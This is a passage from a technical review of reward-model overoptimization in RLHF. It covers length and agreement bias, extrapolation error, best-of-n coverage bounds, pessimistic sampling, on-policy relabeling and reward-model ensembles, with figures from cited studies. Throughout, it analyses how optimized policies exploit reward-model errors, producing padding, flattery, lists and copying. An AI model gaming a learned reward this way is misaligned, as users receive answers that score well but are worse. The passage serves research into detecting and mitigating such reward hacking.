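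Comparisons across modes fix this gap directly, and it shouldn't take many. In the first example, A's gold reward is 1.0 higher than B's. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, they choose A 73% of the time, while the reward model predicts 43%. With 100 comparisons, the sampling error is about 4 percentage points, so the mismatch would be obvious. Errors within a mode are much harder to correct because they differ from answer to answer.

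New comparisons won't help if the annotators prefer the worse kind of answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases to the preference data and counters them with counterfactual examples, which are extra training examples built to target a particular bias. This requires developers to know which bias to target.

Another approach is to estimate an offset for each kind of answer and apply it to all scores for that kind. *CHARM* (2025) does this for each language model's answers, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. It then trains a new reward model on the corrected data. In a further experiment, it sorts prompts into six categories, such as mathematics and creative writing, and estimates a separate offset for each. This added 0.9 points on RM-Bench, a test of how well reward models rank answers.

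That is a small gain, and ranking accuracy doesn't show how much gold reward a policy would keep under strong optimization. An offset also corrects a mode's average score but not the spread of its scores, so a mode with very noisy scores could still dominate the chosen answers.

### Separating length from quality

The simplest correction for length fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that this kind of correction raised the average RewardBench score, another measure of ranking accuracy, by 3.11 points across 33 reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that the method assumes true quality doesn't depend on length. When a question needs a long proof, subtracting the length effect also removes some of the credit for a complete answer.

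A different design builds the separation into the reward model, which has two output layers, or heads. Training pushes one head to follow length and the other, the quality head, to be unrelated to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that this brought the quality head's correlation with length close to zero while largely preserving its accuracy. Policies trained with this design also did better than others at the same answer length.

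Other corrections are only partial. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods it compared. Lowering λ can undo a partial correction, because in the formula for mode shares, the share depends on the advantage divided by λ. Cutting mode B's 0.3-point advantage by 12%, the same proportion as the fall in correlation, lowers its share at λ = 0.1 from 69% to 61%. Lowering λ by 12% then returns the share to 69%.

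Fein and colleagues corrected existing reward models without retraining them. They averaged a model's internal activations separately over padded and concise answers, and used the difference between the averages as a direction that represents length. Before scoring each answer, they removed the component of its activations along that direction. In the oldest model, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067. A newer model had penalized padding too much, so the slight rise in its correlation, from 0.267 to 0.305, was also an improvement.

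The benefits under optimization were small. With best-of-64 on new prompts, the average size of the correlation among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Four of the five reward models then chose better answers by a measure that adjusts for length. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias was probably reducing best-of-64's accuracy very little there. Average accuracy on a broad ranking benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

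Correcting the reward during training had a larger effect on length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales rewards within each group of sampled answers. In the setting where ordinary training doubled answer length, rescaling kept the average at 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

Agreement with the user is harder to correct. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction for agreement, they could not reduce the reward models' support for wrong suggestions without reducing their support for correct ones or causing other harm. This is probably because a reward model needs to represent agreement to score answers properly when the user is right. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that an earlier method did reduce flattering feedback under best-of-n by penalizing a similar internal signal, but also warns that correcting one bias can redirect optimization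 toward another.

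## Errors on answers unlike the training data

Optimization changes how a policy writes. If its new answers are longer or stranger than any the annotators compared, the reward model has to extrapolate.

Suppose the true reward of an answer depends only on its length x, in hundreds of words, and equals 4x − x². It peaks at 200 words and falls back to zero at 400. The annotators compared answers of 50 to 150 words, and the reward model can only learn a straight line. A good fit is r̂ = 2x + 1, whose error is (x − 1)². Between 50 and 150 words, the error never exceeds 0.25 and the line ranks every pair correctly. But at 200 words, the predicted reward is 5 and the true reward is 4. At 300 words they are 7 and 3, and at 400 words they are 9 and 0.

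If the reference policy never wrote more than 150 words, best-of-n would do no harm here, because it only returns answers the policy wrote. Reinforcement learning can push answers past that length. It makes the longer answers more common, so the next batch contains some that are longer still, and those score higher again.

Extra comparisons of short answers wouldn't change the line. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes this point in general. With unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's answers, training finds the reward model parameters that fit those answers best. If no parameters match human preferences exactly, different ones will usually fit the current policy's answers better, so standard RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

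A more flexible reward model could fit the curve, but it would need a safeguard against fitting noise, and that safeguard causes other problems where data is scarce. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied this outside language modeling. They simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no placement rule could beat random assignment. They applied a published method that predicts employment, picks the placements with the best predictions and estimates the benefit from a predictive model. The method estimated false gains of around 60%.

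Bastani and colleagues also proved that such false gains can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on held-out data and the evaluation uses a second model trained on separate data. Safeguards against overfitting pull predictions toward zero where data is scarce, and training the second model on separate data doesn't remove that bias. By analogy, a second reward model trained on the same kind of comparisons is a poor check on an optimized policy.

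### Low average error, high regret

Regret is the gold reward that a policy gives up relative to a better one. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that if a reward model's error on its data is low enough, a policy optimized against it will have low regret. It also proves that for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalizes distance from the reference policy.

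Both results can be true because a small average error still allows a large error on a rare answer. If an answer has probability p in the data, an error e on it adds p·e² to the mean squared error. When the mean squared error is ε², the error on that answer can therefore be as large as ε/√p. With ε = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, an answer that appears once in a hundred can have an error of 1, the largest possible. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 on a one-in-a-million answer would require ε to be 0.0001 or less. Any particular long answer is usually far rarer than that, so the guarantee has little practical use.

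### How coverage limits every method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much a given error can cost. In their framework, a method can sample answers from the reference policy, see each one's proxy reward and probability, and return one of them. They measure its regret against a comparison policy π*, and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's own answers. The other quantity they need is a coverage coefficient:

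C(π) = the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over answers y drawn from π

A small C means good coverage, in that the reference policy already fairly often writes the answers π favors. If one kind of answer makes up a share p of the reference policy's output, and π returns only answers of that kind in the same relative proportions, then C = 1/p. For best-of-n, the density n·u^(n−1) gives C = n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2.

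The coefficient limits how much error a policy can run into. An average over π's answers is also an average over the reference policy's answers, with each one weighted by π/π_ref. The mean square of those weights is C, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average size of the error under π ≤ √(C(π)·ε²)

With ε = 0.05, a policy with C = 100 can have an average error of up to 0.5.

Huang and colleagues proved that every method has this weakness. For any method and any C from 16 up to the largest value possible for the reference policy, there is a case in which the method's regret is at least ¼·√(C·ε²).

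For example, suppose answers of kinds A and B each make up 1% of the reference policy's output, and the reward model scores both at 0.5. In one scenario, A's gold reward is 0.85 and B's is 0.15. In the other, these are reversed. The reward model scores all other answers correctly, at 0.5 or less. The mean squared error is 0.02 × 0.35², so its square root, ε, is about 0.05. A policy that always returns the better kind has C = 100. A method gets the same information in both scenarios, however many answers it samples, so in at least one of them its average gold reward is at most 0.5 and its regret is at least 0.35.

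### When best-of-n is good enough

For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues proved that regret is at most about

C/n + √n·ε

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term covers the risk that n draws contain nothing as good as the comparison policy's answers. The second is the cost of selecting on errors, and it grows with n because best-of-n's own coverage coefficient does.

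The best compromise is an n of about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of about (C·ε²)^(1/3). This is worse than the limit of √(C·ε²). For example, if C·ε² is 0.01, the regret is about 0.22 and the limit is 0.10. In some cases, no choice of n can close this gap.

Best-of-n does reach the limit, apart from a logarithmic factor, when the largest value of π*/π_ref is close to its average C. If n is a few times that largest value, the samples almost certainly include a good enough answer, so n need not be larger, which would add error. This condition holds for questions with right and wrong answers. If 5% of the reference policy's answers are correct, a policy that returns only those, in their original proportions, makes each one 20 times as probable. The average and the maximum are then both 20, and 60 samples include a correct answer about 95% of the time.

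### A method that does not get worse with more samples

In best-of-n, n controls both how hard the method searches and how far it trusts the reward model. InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, uses a separate setting η for trust. It aims for the policy that maximizes

E[r̂(y)] − η·½(C(π) − 1)

The penalty ½(C(π) − 1) is a standard measure of distance called the χ²-divergence. Since C also appears in the bound on error, the penalty directly limits how much error the policy can run into. The solution is

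π(y) = π_ref(y)·max(0, (r̂(y) − c)/η)

where c is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers that score below c have no chance, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. With rewards between 0 and 1 and η = 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as probable as it was before. A KL penalty with λ = 0.1 allows a factor of up to about 22,000.

The algorithm samples n answers and finds the c at which their weights average 1. It then goes through sampled answers in turn, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. This takes somewhat more than 1/η samples. Increasing n further only brings the output closer to the same fixed policy.

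Suppose a flaw affects one answer in a thousand and raises its score to 1, while all other answers score 0.5. With η = 0.1, InferenceTimePessimism returns a flawed answer about 0.6% of the time, no matter how large n is, while best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. But InferenceTimePessimism would also return an equally rare answer that deserved its score of 1 only about 0.6% of the time.

With η close to ε/√C, the algorithm's regret matches the limit up to a constant. Developers know neither ε nor C, so they have to tune η. If performance starts above the guaranteed level, it can still fall as n grows, but not below that level.

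Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm with several policies on school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of a small model, Phi-3-Mini, in percent. The first figure in each cell is for best-of-8,192 and the second is for InferenceTimePessimism.

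| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better than best-of-n in 8 of the 12 cases, but only the difference for OASST on GSM8K is clearly larger than the margins of error. Those are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points elsewhere. The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism, because it used the best η for each case while n stayed fixed at 8,192. Huang and colleagues suspect the differences are small because every answer was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts best-of-n does well in that setting.

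### Penalizing unfamiliar answers one by one

Pessimism means lowering a score where the reward model is uncertain. InferenceTimePessimism applies it to the whole distribution, without information about which high scores are uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* argues that this also holds back better answers that are only slightly unusual. Its method, Caution, penalizes individual answers instead. Disagreement among several reward models can also indicate uncertainty, but Caution needs only one reward model.

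The method takes the activations in one layer of the reward model as a target. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those activations on ordinary answers that the policy wrote to training problems. This requires no labels. The predictor should be accurate on similar answers and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its squared error u(y) can serve as a penalty. Best-of-n then picks the answer with the highest

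r̂(y) − w·u(y)

where w sets the strength of the penalty. The idea reverses a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching states where its predictor fails.

The main tests used a 3-billion-parameter policy, the OASST reward model and up to n = 512 answers per problem. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K problems, so the harder mathematics of MATH-500 and the non-mathematical reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard were new to it. The first figure in each cell is the best accuracy at any n, and the second is the accuracy at n = 512.

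| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 81.3% / 80.3% | 82.6% / 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 12.3% / 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 22.9% / 22.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the penalty with the reward model prevented most of the decline in accuracy and reached a higher peak. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative, and compares the best accuracy with Caution to the reward model's accuracy at n = 512. When both are measured at n = 512, the difference is 9.6 percentage points. On the two harder sets, the penalty worked best without the reward model.

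Caution, whose predictor learns to match the reward model's activations, reached 81.0% accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512. When the predictor learned to match a random network instead, accuracy never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors roughly halved the prediction error but ended at 78% to 80% accuracy, while simpler ones ended at 81% to 82%. This is probably because a very capable predictor also reproduces the activations on unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer flags them.

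The theory behind Caution covers a much simpler case. Each answer is a list of features drawn from a normal distribution, and the true reward and the reward model's score are both linear functions of those features. True quality depends only on certain familiar directions in the feature space, where the reward model is exactly right. All of the reward model's error lies in the other directions, which are absent from the predictor's training data. Under these assumptions, Caution's shortfall from the best available answer stays below a fixed limit as n grows, while best-of-n always loses the same fraction of the possible gain.

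If quality and error have equal variance, that fraction is 29%, as with independent, normally distributed noise. Gold reward still rises with n under the theory, so it doesn't explain the declines in the experiments. It also assumes that unfamiliar features never improve an answer. The penalty would be zero if the reward model overrated something familiar, such as flattery that annotators often saw and liked.

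### Moving the training data to the policy

The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, as Wolf and colleagues did over four rounds. Every 300 steps, they put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and measured how much the two distributions differed on 2,000 new instructions. In each round, the difference was smallest when the policy's answers resembled those in that round's comparisons. It grew again as the policy moved further away, and grew fastest in the first round. Out-of-distribution error would produce this pattern, but stronger selection on other errors could also widen the difference at large distances.

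*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates two benefits of new comparisons. Adding more comparisons improves the reward model's fit on its training distribution, and using answers closer to the policy's own reduces the mismatch between that distribution and the policy's. The theory gives no rule for dividing a labelling budget between these two goals.

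Because new labels are expensive, Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. They periodically retrain the reward model, weighting each old comparison by the product of π/π_ref for its two answers, so that comparisons of answers the current policy would write count for more. On summarization and chatbot tasks, this method beat standard PPO and DPO without new labels.

The weights can become extreme. At a KL divergence of 3 nats, a typical pair of answers from the new policy has a weight of about 20 × 20, or 400, so a few comparisons can dominate the training. Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces this problem but makes the correction less exact. Weighting also can't supply missing data. In the length example, giving most of the weight to answers near 150 words would improve the line by reducing its slope from 2 to 1, but no weighting of those comparisons could train the straight-line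 model to predict that quality falls beyond 200 words.

Other methods update the reward model during training without new human judgments. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) takes a reward model trained on old comparisons, keeps adapting it to the latest policy's answers, and reports that the policy improves faster as a result.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains the reward model on labels derived from its own scores. The method, SAVE, estimates the average score for each prompt, treats answers well above it as good and answers well below it as bad, and trains the reward model to separate them further. Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with the updated reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.24% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, up from 51.68%.

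*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model a second source of information, the policy's internal activations. R2M also updates a small part of the reward model at every step, using the answers that model scored highest and lowest. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.4% to 34.5%, and the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

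The gains are real, but neither method checks the reward model's judgments against an outside source. If the reward model overrates a new kind of answer, such as the 400-word answer in the length example, that answer enters the training data as a good example. Self-labelling can make results worse. In one of R2M's control experiments, updating only the reward model's output layer on its own scores raised the chat win rate to 31.0% but cut the win rate on summaries from 75.3% to 66.9%. The held-out comparisons came from an existing dataset, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the reward model judged the optimized policy's answers any better.

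### Rare mistake or unfamiliar answer?

A reward model can give a bad answer a high score even if its training data included similar answers, so the high score alone doesn't show that the answer is out of distribution. A dataset of 90,000 comparisons contains up to 180,000 answers. If one in a thousand answers has a particular flaw, about 180 of them would have it, and a wrong score for such an answer is an error on a kind of answer that was in the training data. A flaw found in one in a million answers would probably not appear at all. The reference policy can write both kinds of answer, but only the rarer kind is out of distribution in any useful sense.

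A fairer test of whether unfamiliarity or selection explains the errors would use unfamiliar answers that weren't selected by proxy reward. The optimized policy's answers can't settle this, because optimization favors answers with large positive errors, whether or not they resemble the training data. In the length example, an experimenter could ask the reference policy for 400-word answers and measure the errors on those. If they were no larger than on ordinary answers, selection would be the better explanation for the optimized policy's errors.

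Another test would be to train three reward models, each with the same number of newly labeled comparisons added. The first set would contain random answers from the reference policy, the second that policy's highest-scoring answers, and the third answers from the optimized policy that the reference policy almost never writes. If the second set fixes the problem, the reward model was making rare mistakes on answers within the reference policy's normal range. If only the third set works, the errors were out of distribution.

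Wolf and colleagues ran part of this experiment when they prevented the collapse in gold reward by labeling only the latest policy's answers. But an optimized policy also makes many more of the mistakes that used to be rare, so labels on its answers would correct those too.

The success of Caution is also ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer also ignored the required format, so the reward model may have been overrating a recognizable kind of answer, which would count as wrong mode selection. The predictor also learned what is typical of the policy's answers, as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, but an answer can be unusual for the policy and still resemble many that annotators compared.

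## What ensembles of reward models repair and what they leave

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores a developer combines into one. If the members make different mistakes, averaging cancels much of the error, but a mistake that every member makes remains in full. Developers can therefore also use averaging to investigate what caused a case of overoptimization. The harmful errors probably differed between members if averaging fixes it, and were probably shared if it doesn't.

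### Shared and separate errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each member's error as c + u, where c is the part all members share and u is the part specific to one member. If these parts are independent, the average of J members has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

In the earlier noise example, quality and error both had a variance of 1, and best-of-64 raised gold reward by about 1.66. If the ensemble members share none of their error, averaging four of them cuts the error variance to 0.25 and raises the gain to about 2.09. If they share half of the error variance, four members give a gain of 1.84, and an unlimited number would give only 1.91.

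Members of real ensembles share many of their errors. Afrin and Shihab found that averaging four judges from a pool of several model families reduced error only as much as averaging 1.5 independent judges would. In the noise example, that would raise the gain to about 1.8, an improvement roughly a third as large as four independent members would bring. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and they proved that random noise in such a judge can't be distinguished from a mistake shared by the whole ensemble.

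Averaging does not help in the earlier two-mode example if every member scores the worse mode, B, 0.3 above mode A. The average then has the same 0.3 gap, and training at λ = 0.1 raises B's share from 10% to 69%, regardless of the number of members. If instead only one of four members scores B at 1.3 and the others correctly score it at 0, the average is 0.325, well below A's score of 1.0, and the same training almost eliminates B.

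So an ensemble can repair wrong mode selection when its members misjudge the modes differently, which could easily happen if annotators rarely compared the two modes. It can also fail to repair within-mode exploitation if all its members learned the same mistake from the same mislabeled comparison. The distinction between shared and separate errors therefore does not match the three-way split.

### Ways to combine the scores

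Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. Mean optimization averages the members' scores, and worst-case optimization takes the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

mean score − w·(variance of the members' scores)

The table applies these rules to four possible answers, with five members and w = 0.5.

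| Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 from all five | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 from all five | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Averaging lets a single score of 6 lift an answer above one that all five members score at 1.8. The two pessimistic rules prevent this, but a single score of 0 also makes them reject an answer that the other four members score at 3. No rule lowers a score on which all five members agree, even if all five are wrong.

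The rules also differ in how they handle the arbitrary constant each member may add to all its scores for a prompt. These constants don't change how the mean ranks the answers, but they can change which member gives the lowest score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

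### Strong results with random label errors

Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on preferences from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The five models learned from the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the output layer's initial values and the order of the examples. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

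The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Gold reward never declined under the two pessimistic rules, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of λ = 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, 20 times as strong, which considerably reduced gold reward. Ensembles of four reward models clearly did better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth usually helped little.

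This is good evidence that ensembles repair errors from random variation in training. All the members saw the same flipped labels, so the large improvement suggests that those labels led to different errors in different members. But the design also favored ensembles, because the labels were flipped at random and the preferences came from a model, so there was no human bias toward, say, flattery for all the members to learn.

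### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarizing online posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For the third, summarizing news articles accurately, they trained reward models on examples labeled for whether one text supports another. They also varied the random seed used in pretraining, which Coste and colleagues had kept fixed. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again with different seeds.

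The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. On post summaries, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet more than half the time, two reward models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different answers out of the same 16, so the preference data had left much of their behavior undetermined.

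Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles of five. In best-of-n on post summaries, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining seed raised it to 90%. Under reinforcement learning, measured quality fell most often with single reward models. With ensembles of differently pretrained members, it fell only when the reward models were of the smallest size.

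A larger reward model trained on the same preference data scored those results, and it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they still found ensembles better than single models, but also more overoptimization under reinforcement learning. An evaluator trained on the same data can therefore make an ensemble look safer than it is.

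The choice of ensemble members seems to matter more than the rule for combining them. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between rules, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five judges on 120 mathematics problems, and none clearly beat the mean. The three that scored higher each got only one more problem right. Only 3% of the policy's answers were correct, so this test could have missed a moderate advantage. Coste and colleagues found a clear benefit from pessimistic rules, but with very noisy labels.

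### Errors that every member shares

Even the ensembles whose members were pretrained differently left several failures almost untouched. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data contained a list. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers contained one, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used individually.

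For post summaries, training against the ensemble doubled both the average length and the amount of text copied from the original post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the trained policy took both far beyond what was typical in the preference data. In the news task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Ensembles helped only slightly there, and varying the pretraining seed made little difference.

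These failures probably have different causes. The growth in lists looks like wrong mode selection, because lists were already present in the training data. But Eisenstein and colleagues did not compare the true quality of lists and other answers, so some of the change may have been harmless. The long summaries look more like out-of-distribution reward error, in which all the members extrapolate a mild preference for length too far. In the news task, a short summary without numbers makes fewer claims that could be wrong. The reward models may have measured accuracy well, but nobody had trained them to reward detail, and adding more models to the ensemble can't correct that.

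### What an ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain mathematically why shared errors survive. They start from the exact solution of training with a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r̂/λ)/Z. For any prompt, the resulting gain in gold reward is

Cov(r, exp(r̂/λ)/Z)

where the covariance is over the reference policy's answers. The gain is large when training multiplies the probability of good answers by more than that of bad ones. Compared with training on the gold reward itself, each answer's weight changes by a factor proportional to exp(e/λ).

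Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the gold reward lost by using a proxy grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. The weights do grow this way, but the loss is bounded when rewards are bounded. In the two-mode example, the loss from using the proxy instead of the gold reward is 0.09 at λ = 1, 0.23 at λ = 0.3, 0.69 at λ = 0.1 and 0.98 at λ = 0.05. It cannot exceed 1, the difference in gold reward between the modes.

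One analysis treats each ensemble member as a random draw from a training process, and defines r̄ as the average score that an unlimited number of such members would give. The gap in gold reward between the policy trained on the ensemble's mean score and the policy trained on r̄ shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of members. If r̄ equals the gold reward, a growing ensemble therefore approaches the result of training on the gold reward itself, but if r̄ is biased, it approaches the policy that is best under the biased score.

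This explains why pretraining the members with different seeds helps. When members differ only in their fine-tuning seed, r̄ keeps every quirk of the pretrained network they share. Varying the pretraining seed averages out many of those quirks too, but r̄ still contains the annotators' biases and any errors in the training data they share.

The theorem is little help in deciding how many members an ensemble needs. Its bound includes a constant that can be as large as exp(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest possible score in absolute value. With M = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is about 5 billion, so the guarantee is useless for an ensemble of five. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments with ensembles. Their theory also covers only the exact solution, and their own reinforcement learning runs fell well short of it.

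### Cheaper designs

Running ten reward models takes about ten times the memory and computation of one. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reduces both by putting ten output layers on a single shared network, which takes up about 9.34 gigabytes, compared with roughly 90 for ten separate models. But the members share everything except their last layer, which limits how much their mistakes can differ.

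*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the reward models' weights instead of their scores. The models are fine-tuned from one pretrained network, with different settings and data orders, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. On summaries, a policy trained with it beat a policy trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging more models raised the measured quality and delayed its collapse, but did not prevent it. The judge in these tests had also supplied the preference labels, so the tests couldn't reveal a bias that the reward models had learned from it.

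Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the members' weights handles wrong labels better than averaging their scores. If all the members memorize the same mislabeled example, their average score for it is wrong too. But they may store the mistake in different weights, and averaging the weights then weakens it. This needn't contradict the large gains that Coste and colleagues found with noisy labels, because members can memorize the same training example and still make different errors on new answers.

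Weight averaging works only when the models share their pretraining, so it can't use differences in pretraining, the kind of diversity that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) found that averaging improved two types of reward model on a ranking benchmark but made a third type worse, one that predicted a distribution of scores and had a different training loss.

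Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the diversity inside one network. They copy some of its layers into eight parallel experts. One expert is always active, and the network learns which of the others to use for each token. After training the network on preferences, they merge the experts back into an ordinary reward model. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better variants of their method generally reached higher gold reward than a weight-averaged model and all three score-combining rules.

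Gold reward still fell after its peak. In one setting, it fell with the merged model but generally kept rising when Fu and Xue left the experts separate, so merging may have removed something useful. The comparison is also weakened because the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and because the ordinary reward model was a poor baseline, ranking only 44.6% of pairs correctly on one test set, worse than chance.

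### When disagreement is a useful warning

Uncertainty-weighted optimization assumes that members disagree where they are wrong. In the model of Afrin and Shihab, however, the expected variance among the members' scores is

Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation from the scores can reveal the shared error c. If an answer's true quality were 1 point lower and every member's error on it 1 point higher, the scores would be the same. Finding the shared error requires outside evidence, such as human judgments or answers that a program can check.

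Disagreement is most informative on familiar cases. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tested this with world models, networks that predict how a physical scene will change. When the models predicted one step ahead within the training distribution, a prediction from the worst quarter had higher disagreement than one from the rest 80% of the time. This ranking became less reliable as the models predicted further ahead, even though disagreement kept growing.

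Reward models show some of the same pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members ranked answers less consistently as reinforcement learning changed the policy, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the members had different pretraining. So disagreement gives some warning of unfamiliar answers. But the members also agreed in favoring long summaries and lists.

The earlier length example, in which a straight line fitted to short answers overrates long ones, shows how both can happen. Suppose several members fit lines that give the same score at 100 words but have slopes that vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 points per 100 words.

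| Answer length | Average error | Standard deviation among members |
|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 300 words | 4 | 0.2 |
| 400 words | 9 | 0.3 |

Disagreement grows with distance from the data, but the error grows much faster. With w = 0.5, the uncertainty penalty at 400 words is 0.045 points, while the error is 9 points. Members that differed in shape as well as slope would disagree more and give a better warning.

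Models from different companies can also agree on wrong answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models carried about as much information as 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. The models were classifying sentence pairs, not scoring a policy's answers. Kohli also deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the errors may be defensible readings.

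Optimization can exploit mistakes that the reward models in an ensemble share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgments of several evaluators. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy on school mathematics still rose and then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

Penalizing disagreement creates a further problem because it trains the policy to reduce disagreement. In the noisy-label experiments by Coste and colleagues, the variance among members grew by about 150% when the policy was trained on the mean score, but by only about 20% under the uncertainty penalty. The penalty discouraged answers that only some members overrated but not answers that all of them overrated, so low disagreement at the end of such a run is weak evidence that the scores are right.

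## What regularization repairs and what it leaves

Unlike an ensemble, regularization leaves the score unchanged and limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy, usually through a KL penalty. The penalty contains no information about which high scores are wrong. In the exact solution, π ∝ π_ref·exp(r̂/λ), the answers with the highest proxy reward always gain the most probability relative to the reference policy. The penalty weight λ affects the size of this shift but not which answers it favors most.

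### When a KL penalty amounts to early stopping

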